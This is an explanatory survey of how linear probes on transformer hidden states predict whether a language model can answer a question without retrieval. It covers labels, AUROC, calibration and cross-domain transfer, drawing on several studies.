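# Probing hidden states to predict whether a language model needs retrieval

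## The retrieval decision, hidden states and probes

A large language model stores a great deal of factual information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model can also use documents that a search system finds and adds to its prompt. Many systems search for every question. Adaptive retrieval searches only for some, so it needs a way to predict which questions the model would get wrong without retrieval. One family of methods makes this prediction from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. A small classifier, called a probe, takes activations as input and estimates whether the model's answer without retrieval will be right.

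*Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives "Who is the author of Harry Potter?" as an example of a question a model knows the answer to. One of its examples of a question the model can't answer is which country Michael J. Fox was born in. The model can answer the first question closed-book, meaning from its parameters without any documents, but it needs a search for the second. Fox was born in Canada, but a model could easily guess the United States, where he made his career.

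### What each mistake costs

A needless search costs money and slows the response. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, plus the usual charge for the retrieved text, which counts as input again in every later turn of the conversation. That text can be long. The documentation's sample response, which looks up Claude Shannon's date of birth, uses 6,039 input tokens (words or pieces of words). Mallen, Asai and colleagues found in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) that adding a retrieved passage to the prompt almost doubled the response time of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

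The third drawback of retrieval is that a bad passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mallen's group put questions to GPT-3 with and without the top passage from a retriever. Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and made 10% wrong; the model got 24% right both ways and 49% wrong both ways. The passage contained the correct answer 88% of the time when retrieval corrected the model's answer and only 14% of the time when it made the answer wrong. GPT-3 therefore scored 34% alone and 41% with constant retrieval. Retrieving only when it helped would have raised the score to 51%, and adaptive retrieval is meant to close that gap. On some datasets, constant retrieval is worse than none. Cheng and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's score on WebQuestions from 59.8% to 54.0%, but raised it on TriviaQA from 62.2% to 68.7%.

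Search can also lead a model to answer questions that have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on a balanced set of answerable and unanswerable questions. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, and the computation used per correct response about doubled. Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B; across the other eight, abstention fell by about two and a half points.

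When a model skips a search it needs, the result is a false answer, usually one that looks no different from a true one. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that when a model lacks a fact, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident-looking. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). The paper attributes part of the problem to benchmarks, most of which award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

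### Retrieval by popularity

An early rule for adaptive retrieval relied on how often the web discusses a fact instead of on the model's internals. Mallen and colleagues reasoned that a model memorises frequently discussed facts, and they used monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from Wikidata entries, using templates for 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters.

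Their rule retrieves when the entity in the question has fewer page views than a threshold, which is set separately for each kind of relation to maximise accuracy on a development set. The best version reached 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best system that treated all questions alike, and the method cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Models below 10 billion parameters gained much less because they could answer so few questions without retrieval that the rule sent nearly every question to the retriever.

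Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, refined the idea by counting how often the entity and the relation occur together, since a famous person can have obscure attributes. Popularity remains informative, and *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) reports that closed-book accuracy drops steeply on rare relations even for the strongest model it tested. But the rule requires identifying the entity and the relation in a free-form question, which is far easier with PopQA's templated questions than with those of real users. Popularity is also a property of the question, so two models with the same threshold would search for the same questions, whatever each had learned.

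Commercial systems now often let the model decide whether to retrieve. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for information such as recent events and current prices, and answers directly when a request draws on established facts. Sorting requests by how stable the information is is useful, but a particular model may still lack an established fact. Probing is an attempt to detect such gaps in a model's knowledge.

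### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and assigns each token a starting vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer; *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) writes it as h, indexed by token position and layer. After the last layer, an output head converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

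At the first layers, the state for "Fox" mostly reflects the word itself. At higher layers it can carry the full name, then facts about the person, then something close to the coming answer. Researchers can check this by removing all layers after a chosen one and feeding the remaining hidden state directly to the output head, as *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) did with Qwen3.5-9B. With 24 of its 32 layers in place, the model kept 94% of its ability to look up a value given in the prompt but only 47% of its performance on tests of stored knowledge. Performance on the knowledge tests improved gradually with depth. This is one model with an unusual mixture of attention types, so the exact figures may not carry over to others, but they show why the choice of layer matters when reading off what a model knows.

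There are three usual places to take the reading.

- **The last token of the question.** In most language models a token receives information only from tokens before it, so this is the first position that can reflect the whole question. The probe can run before the model has written a word. Cheng and colleagues read the last layer here, and because the model must process the question anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost.
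- **The name of the entity.** A probe on the final token of "Michael J. Fox" can pick up whether the model has information about the person, though not yet whether it has the fact in question if the question mentions that later. Work on this position also uses sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many directions, often with a readable meaning.
- **The generated answer.** The probe now has a specific claim to judge, at the price of generating it first. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a probe on the last token of question plus answer, with one correct and one incorrect answer for every question. Since each question appears once under each label, a probe that registered only how hard the question is would do no better than chance.

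Studies also differ in how they use the model's layers. *LUMOS* trains a separate probe for each layer and keeps the one that does best on development data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, join the last-token states of all layers into one long vector. Software can also limit which layers are available. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) generated responses with vLLM, a widely used program for running models quickly, but vLLM exposed only the last layer. Collecting the rest required passing every prompt and response through a second, slower implementation.

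### The linear probe and the threshold rule

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability that the question is known. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses three, with h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), w = (1.0, 0.5, −0.4) and b = 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0. Adding b gives 0.3, so p = sigmoid(0.3), which is about 0.57.

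The rule is then to retrieve if p is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 this question goes to the search system; with 0.5 the model answers from memory. (Some studies label the opposite case as positive. Sun and colleagues predict the probability that a tool is necessary, so their system calls the tool when the number is high.)

The 0.6 threshold could come from assigning a loss of 2 units to a needless search and 3 units to a missed one, after deducting the loss from the search that would have prevented the wrong answer. Searching loses 2 units with probability p, and answering directly loses 3 units with probability 1 − p, so searching has the lower expected loss when 2p < 3(1 − p), that is, when p < 0.6. This calculation assumes that a search always corrects a wrong answer and never damages a right one, which the GPT-3 figures above contradict. The decision should instead depend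 on retrieval benefit, which is answer quality with retrieval minus answer quality without it.

Training fits w and b to labeled questions while the language model stays fixed. The standard loss is −log p for a known question and −log(1 − p) for an unknown one, so the toy prediction of 0.57 gives a loss of 0.55 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. A penalty on large weights is common, and it is especially important when a hidden state contains more numbers than there are training questions. Sun and colleagues, for example, had 900 training examples for a vector that spans every layer.

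A simple probe is preferable because a large classifier might learn to solve the task itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the hidden state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives this reason for using linear probes. A successful linear probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not whether the model uses it, a distinction that *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) draws explicitly.

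### Where the labels come from

There is no record of what a model knows, so researchers have it answer questions and grade the answers. The procedure that needs the least compute uses a single closed-book answer, often generated greedily, meaning that the model always outputs its most probable next token. Sun and colleagues use a single answer, forcing the model to respond without tools and labeling the task tool-unnecessary if it succeeds. Cheng and colleagues use a much stricter test. They sample ten responses to each TriviaQA question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and call the question known only if all ten are correct.

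The two rules can disagree about the same model and question. Suppose the model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.55. Greedy decoding outputs that answer every time, so the greedy rule labels the question known. The strict rule will almost certainly label it unknown, because the chance that ten independent samples are all correct is 0.55^10, or about 0.25%. Even at a probability of 0.9, the strict rule would label the question known only 35% of the time. A probe trained on greedy labels therefore learns to predict whether the correct answer is the model's most likely one, while a probe trained on strict labels learns to predict whether the model is nearly certain of it. The second probe's p will be lower, so a threshold tuned for one kind of label will be wrong for the other. If the finished system answers greedily, strict labels will also make it retrieve for questions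 it would have answered correctly without retrieval.

Another option is to ask the question again in different words and check whether the answer stays the same. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes this as a way to find questions on which a model should learn to say "I don't know".

Labels based on whether the model answered correctly don't separate knowledge from lucky guesses. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models can often infer a person's nationality from their name, and that they tend to answer questions about colour with a common one such as red. When these guesses are right, they are labelled correct, so the probe learns to predict whether the model will answer correctly, by knowledge or by guessing. That may be good enough for deciding when to search, but it doesn't establish that the model knows the answer.

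### Ranking and thresholds

Accuracy is a poor score for a probe when one label is much more common than the other. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, 17% of the cases for one Llama model were positive, so a classifier that always predicted "negative" would be right 83% of the time. Papers therefore tend to report AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

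Suppose a probe gives three known questions the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown questions 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each known question with each unknown one gives six pairs. The known question scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Halving all five scores doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on their order. But every score is now below 0.6, so a system with that threshold would search for all five questions, where before it would have searched for both unknown questions and one known one. A fixed threshold also requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 70% of the questions with p near 0.7 turn out to be known.

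Ordinary training choices can make a probe's scores inaccurate as probabilities. The Llama probe just mentioned was trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, although positives were 17% of the real cases. If its probabilities were accurate on the balanced set, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a true rate of about 17%, though the ranking of cases would stay the same. Scores also become inaccurate when a probe is applied to a dataset that is harder or easier for the model, so a threshold needs checking on questions like those the system will receive.

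### Signals that compete with a probe

A probe needs labelled data and access to hidden states, and a model's outputs offer cheaper ways to estimate whether it is right.

Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is the confidence a model expresses in words or numbers when asked, for example "90% sure". The instruction to give a birthday only if known also requires the model to judge its own confidence, but as a yes-or-no decision. DeepSeek-V3 failed to follow that instruction three times.

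Token-level confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives its output tokens. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a retrieval system called FLARE. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, the system retrieves documents and the model rewrites the sentence. A threshold of 0 never triggers retrieval, and a threshold of 1 triggers it for every sentence. Unlike a probe on the question, this signal requires a draft. A low probability can also simply mean that the sentence could be phrased well in several ways.

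Sampling consistency is agreement among several answers sampled for the same question. If a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, none of its answers agree, and a system that compares them would trigger a search. However, the system has to generate all three answers first. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the only answers in ten independent trials were 2 and 3, both wrong.

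## Predicting a correct answer from the question alone, within and across domains

A probe on the question alone predicts correctness without sampling several answers. Its AUROC is usually between 0.7 and 0.85 on questions like those in its training set, but varies much more on other kinds of question. Performance on those other kinds matters for retrieval because nobody can label examples of everything users will ask.

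### Early work, 2022 to 2024

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict, from the question and without a proposed answer, whether they would answer correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The training changed the language model itself, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe, and a good score could partly reflect what the extra training added. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained text relevant to the question, so a retrieval system could use it after a search to check whether the passages had helped. On new kinds of task, P(IK) remained informative, but its probabilities matched the models' actual accuracy less closely.

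Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, left the model unchanged and widened the range of tasks. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 prompts of 15 kinds, including question answering, translation, summarisation and dialogue, from over 700 datasets. They graded each response on three automatic measures: whether it followed logically from the reference text, how far its wording overlapped with the reference, and a score based on questions generated from the text. They labelled a response as good if it passed the logic test and beat the median on the other two measures, and as a hallucination if it failed on all three. Responses on which the measures disagreed got no label, so the probe had to classify only the clearer cases.

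The probe is a small non-linear network that reads the last token of the prompt, and it worked best on deep layers. Its accuracy averaged 84.32% across the 15 tasks, with 96% on number conversion but only 74% on dialogue. When asked whether it could respond accurately, Llama 2 nearly always answered yes. A threshold on perplexity, which measures how improbable the prompt's wording is under the model, worked better than asking but was inconsistent, with 92% accuracy on turning data into text and 50% on translation. The probe took 0.05 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate a response of up to 50 tokens.

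The probe transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on question answering, it was 73% accurate on held-out question-answering datasets and 65% accurate on translation. When trained on translation, it was only 37.5% accurate on question answering, which is worse than a coin flip. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the probe ranked the questions badly or only had its cut-off in the wrong place.

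In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) made the prediction from an entity's name instead. The language model reads a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon", and a linear probe called KEEN takes the hidden state of the name's last token, averaged over three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up the model. From this, KEEN is trained to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. Pythia 12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, got 67% of its questions about George Washington right, so the ideal score for his name would be 0.67.

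The training and test data covered 3,472 entities from PopQA, with about five questions each. In six models, KEEN's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the actual shares, compared with only 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. The size of this lead depends on how one measures popularity. In a separate test on biographies written by Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama, page views transformed with a logarithm and a threshold had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.66 for KEEN. In the other tests, KEEN predicted better than the transformed page views.

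KEEN probes trained on PopQA's short answers also predicted the share of true claims in a generated biography, with a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 for probes trained on biographies. When Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the scores of those entities rose and the others tended to fall. The entities' fame hadn't changed, so this is fairly good evidence that the score reflects what the model has learned. But KEEN gives only one score per entity, so a system can't use it to decide to search for Michael J. Fox's birthplace but answer questions about his films from memory.

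Kossen and colleagues (2024) changed the probe's label instead of its position. Their semantic entropy probes predict how much a model's answers would vary in meaning if it answered repeatedly. To compute semantic entropy, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and takes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share. If eight of ten answers are "Canada" and two are "the United States", the entropy is about 0.50; if all ten agree, it is 0. Labelling requires no reference answers, and the trained probe can be used without sampling. Like other measures of sampling consistency, semantic entropy cannot distinguish a mistake the model always repeats from knowledge. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, review this work and report that semantic entropy labels made transfer to new tasks less sensitive to the choice of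 layer.

### A direction trained on trivia

The cleanest test of transfer between factual subjects comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and a probe even simpler than logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state over questions the model answered correctly, subtracts the average over those it got wrong, and scores new questions along the resulting direction:

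w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with averages of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1), and a question with the hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second entry has no effect because its average is the same for correct and wrong answers.

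The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, and the label is whether the model's single greedy answer is correct. The team took a subset of 60,000 TriviaQA questions, used 10,000 to choose a layer for each model, and trained the direction on the rest. The best layer was near the middle for several models (14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 for Mistral 7B) but close to the top for Llama 3.3 70B (76 of 80). They then applied the trivia direction to five other sets: the country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, the winner of an Olympic event, simple sums, and GSM8K (school-level word problems).

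The direction was compared with two baselines: the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and a classifier that uses only an embedding of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. Both the classifier and the direction were trained on trivia. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

| Test set | Trivia direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
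| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia itself, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, and a version using decision trees beat it for all six. A good score on questions from the same domain is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything specific to the model. The direction did better when the subject changed, beating the text classifier for every model on cities and notable people, and for every model except Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. Stated confidence was mostly close to chance, though for Llama 3.3 70B it scored 0.91 on simple sums, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

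The direction needed little data. About 160 labelled trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 matched the full training set.

The trivia direction failed on GSM8K but did well on simple arithmetic questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?". The choice of layer may partly explain the failure. For Llama 3.3 70B, reading the direction at layer 32 instead of layer 76 raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.98 on simple sums and from 0.50 to 0.63 on GSM8K. The higher figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the layer that worked best on each test set. Even so, a layer chosen on trivia can be a poor choice for other tasks.

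Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, and found that the questions that prompted them lay at the far negative end of the direction, below questions the model tried to answer and got wrong. Confident mistakes scored high, as when Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The direction may measure something like confidence, which usually but not always goes with being right. Its correlation with "I don't know" replies doesn't establish that it causes them.

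### Mathematics and long reasoning

A direction trained on trivia may fail on GSM8K because the hidden states hold no information about success in mathematics, or because that information lies elsewhere in them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the second explanation by training probes on mathematics directly. The probes used logistic regression on the hidden states at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the model's reply, with the layer and token chosen on validation data. The labels recorded whether the greedy answer was correct, whether the most common of five sampled answers was correct, or, for code, whether at least one of five samples succeeded.

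Probes predicting whether the most common of five answers was correct scored 0.84 and 0.85 for two Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.72 and 0.78 on GSM8K. A classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.77 and 0.76 on MATH and just under 0.6 on GSM8K. On programming problems, the probes scored higher, at 0.91 and 0.90 for two Qwen coding models, but the word-frequency classifier scored 0.86 and 0.84, so the wording of the task accounts for much of the probes' success there.

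The two studies' GSM8K labels also measure different behaviour. In the trivia study, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 36% of GSM8K without being prompted to reason. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' set-up, a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model solved 69%, probably because it could write out its working. If so, the trivia study's labels show whether a model can answer more or less immediately, while Lugoloobi and colleagues' labels show whether it can work the answer out.

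Within mathematics, probes transferred fairly well for ordinary models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.72 on GSM8K, compared with 0.77 for one trained on GSM8K. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.79 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH. Probes transferred less well for models trained to reason at length. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.52 on GSM8K, which is close to guessing.

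GPT-OSS-20B has three reasoning settings, so the length of reasoning can be changed without changing the model. The average AUROC of linear probes fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. A non-linear probe scored 0.76 at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leaves the information in place but makes it less accessible to a linear probe.

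The evidence for that explanation is very thin. The averages cover three test sets, and the whole advantage of the non-linear probe comes from one of them:

| Test set, high reasoning | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.76 |

GPT-OSS-20B-high solved 28 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2025, so the AUROC is based on 56 pairs of one solved and one failed problem. The linear probe ordered 21 pairs correctly and the non-linear probe 48, but a different score for just one failed problem could change either AUROC by up to 0.5. The linear probe did better on the two larger sets.

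The evidence for the decline itself is stronger. On a test set of nearly 3,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the linear probe's score fell from 0.79 at low reasoning to 0.69 at high, while on MATH it stayed near 0.85. A decline is plausible because the probe uses a hidden state from before the model starts reasoning, and the model can then recover from a bad start or make a new mistake. Deciding whether to search from the question alone could become less accurate in the same way when a model reasons for a long time before answering, although these experiments covered only mathematics and code.

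### What near-orthogonal probe weights imply

Azizian and colleagues argue that no single direction represents correctness across tasks. They trained logistic regression probes for Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini on seven datasets: three factual (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), one reading comprehension (SQuAD), one biology (BioASQ) and two mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K). The probes used hidden states from the end of the generated answer, and the researchers used another language model to judge whether it was correct. The probes transferred among the three factual datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics datasets.

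To explain the failures, the team compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

A value of 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, and a value of 0 means that they are at right angles (orthogonal). Most pairs scored below 0.5, but the pair TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, scored above 0.7.

A right angle matters because a linear probe's score depends only on differences along its weights. In the two-entry example above, the trivia direction was (2, 0). If correct and wrong answers on a biology set differed only in the second entry, both groups would get the same average score, and the trivia direction would rank them no better than chance. A probe trained on the biology set would still classify them easily.

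A probe that is only partly aligned with a task's own probe can still predict correct answers on that task. In an idealised case where hidden states scatter equally in every direction and each probe is a difference between averages, if the task's own probe has an AUROC of 0.85, a probe with a cosine of 0.5 to it would score about 0.70, and one with a cosine of 0.1 about 0.54. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so it is generous to call everything below it near-orthogonal. In a hidden state with 3,584 entries, as in Qwen 2.5 7B, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, positive or negative.

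Real hidden states do not vary equally in all directions, so a probe can transfer between tasks even if the probes trained on those tasks have orthogonal weights. Suppose two entries of the hidden state are always identical. One probe could put all its weight on the first and another all its weight on the second. Their cosine would be 0, but they would give every question the same score. Azizian's team also trained sparse probes, which a penalty forces to use few entries, and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different entries. But such a penalty tends to keep one of two near-identical entries and drop the other, so probes that use different entries could still give similar scores. In their data, the correlation between cosine and loss of AUROC had a magnitude of 0.59, so cosine accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

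The transfer experiments are more convincing than the angles. The team trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever dataset was held out. A weighted combination of the six other probes still did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, even with the best possible weights, chosen using that task's labels. A non-linear network with 16 specialised parts did no better than the simple probe. Yet one linear probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the seven separate probes, so one probe can serve several tasks if its training data includes them.

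Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion a year later in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They gave five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters a question with a candidate answer and took the hidden state at the last token. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and wrong candidates over 50 questions, then chose whichever candidate scored highest along the resulting direction. The best layers were 56 to 70% of the way through each model. When they scored single question-answer pairs for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.58 for the probability the model gave the answer.

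They computed directions from ARC-Challenge, from the high-school biology part of the MMLU exam benchmark, and from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. No two directions from the same model had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17. They conclude that models use separate parts of the hidden state for different kinds of correctness.

Their transfer results only partly fit that account. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the ARC and biology directions were nearly orthogonal, but the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 percentage points over choosing the most probable answer. The direction calibrated on biology itself gave no gain. The biology direction is probably a bad estimate, because MMLU's validation sets have only 10 to 30 questions per subject. Armstrong and colleagues also blame the quality of that data. Such noise pushes cosines towards 0. If the random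 error in each estimate were three times as long as the true direction, two independent estimates of the *same* direction would have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 3²), or 0.1. One can check for this noise by training two probes on separate halves of one dataset and measuring how far their cosine falls below 1.

The evidence for a separation from TruthfulQA looks stronger because both directions work on their own tasks. For the same Qwen model, the ARC direction added 4.8 points on TruthfulQA, while TruthfulQA's own direction added 41.5. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most natural end to a passage, the ARC direction lowered the scores of all three models tested by 11 to 27 points.

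### Whether the findings conflict

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia transferred to other factual questions but not to GSM8K. Azizian's team found transfer among factual datasets but little to mathematics. Moreno Cencerrado's team also found that directions trained on its smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal, except those for cities and notable people, which agrees with Azizian's results. The papers differ in emphasis, with the first stressing a signal that applies across subjects and the second stressing the lack of a universal one.

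| Study | Where the probe reads | What the label records | Transfer that worked | Transfer that was weak or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | End of the prompt | Quality of the model's response | To new question-answering sets | Between question answering and translation |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | End of the question | One greedy answer | From trivia to cities, people and simple sums | From trivia to GSM8K |
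| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Between question and reply | Success in one or five attempts | Between MATH and GSM8K for ordinary models | Between the same sets for some reasoning models |
| Azizian and colleagues | End of the generated answer | A judge's verdict on that answer | Among three factual sets | To biology and mathematics |
| Armstrong and colleagues | End of a supplied answer | Whether the supplied answer is correct | From science questions to biology and history | To TruthfulQA (small gains) and HellaSwag |

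The choice of tasks explains most of the apparent disagreement. Cities, birth years and medals all call for one short fact, as trivia does, so success on them is weak evidence that a probe would work in a medical or legal system. Probes for general facts did poorly on BioASQ, which is closer to that use. Azizian's versions of TriviaQA and SQuAD also included a passage, so the model could answer correctly by understanding the passage instead of relying on memory. These TriviaQA results are therefore not closed-book, even though the dataset has the same name.

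Token position may also matter. The hidden state at the end of an answer reflects the answer's form, which differs between tasks; a GSM8K solution is much longer than the name of a city, for example. When Azizian's team plotted these states in two dimensions, they clustered by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers appeared only as a smaller effect within the clusters. Hidden states taken before the answer lack the difference in answer form, though the wording of the questions still varies between tasks. Measuring how much position contributes would require training probes at both positions on the same models and datasets.

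The labels also differ. A probe on the question predicts whether the model will get it right, which a system needs to know before deciding whether to search, while Armstrong's direction judges an answer that someone else has supplied. Armstrong's team also used the direction to choose among five responses the model wrote to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% of greedy decoding, although picking a correct response whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. The team attributes this to the format, since calibration used short, tidy answers and the model wrote whole sentences. Even so, results on supplied answers can't be assumed to hold for answers the model writes itself.

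### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

A probe can fail on a new domain in two ways, which need different fixes. Its scores may no longer rank questions the model can answer above those it can't, or the ranking may hold while all the scores shift, which leaves the old threshold in the wrong place.

Scores can move simply because the questions look different. Every question in the cities set has the form "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?". Suppose that this wording adds the same vector s to every hidden state. The score of each question then becomes

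w·(h + s) = w·h + w·s

The extra term w·s is the same for every question, so their ranking and the AUROC don't change. But if w·s is −3 and the scores were between −2 and 2, every score now falls below a threshold of 0, and a retrieval system would search for every question. Subtracting w·s from each score, or adding it to the threshold, fixes this.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report both AUROC and the accuracy of a classifier whose threshold comes from the training data, so readers can tell the two failures apart. Their accuracy figures seem to give right and wrong answers equal weight, because the trivia classifier scored 0.500 to 0.503 on GSM8K for all six models, even though the models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems. With equal weighting, a classifier that puts every question in the same class scores 0.5.

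| Model and test set | AUROC of trivia direction | Accuracy with trivia threshold | Accuracy after training on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, cities | 0.840 | 0.500 | 0.774 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cities | 0.842 | 0.515 | 0.762 |
| Mistral 7B, cities | 0.880 | 0.771 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, simple sums | 0.835 | 0.520 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.671 |

On the cities dataset, the direction ranked questions well by whether Ministral would answer them correctly, but the threshold was useless. Mistral had a similar AUROC on the same questions, yet its threshold needed almost no correction, so the dataset alone can't predict how far the threshold shifts. For Llama 3.3 70B on GSM8K, the direction no longer ranked the questions usefully, so no threshold could have helped. Training a new direction on GSM8K raised the AUROC, but only to 0.671.

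The 37.5% accuracy that Ji and colleagues found when they moved a probe from translation to question answering is ambiguous in the same way. It could come from a reversed ranking, or from a reasonable ranking with nearly all scores on one side of the threshold. AUROC would distinguish the two cases, but they used only accuracy and F1, which both depend on the threshold.

More cautious thresholds can reduce the share of wrong answers that probes accept, but they also reject more correct ones. Azizian's team tried conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to choose a threshold that only a fixed share of wrong answers should exceed. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a task absent from training. With the default threshold, probes accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. Standard conformal prediction lowered these figures to 25% and 47%.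 Its guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration set, and a new domain breaks that assumption.

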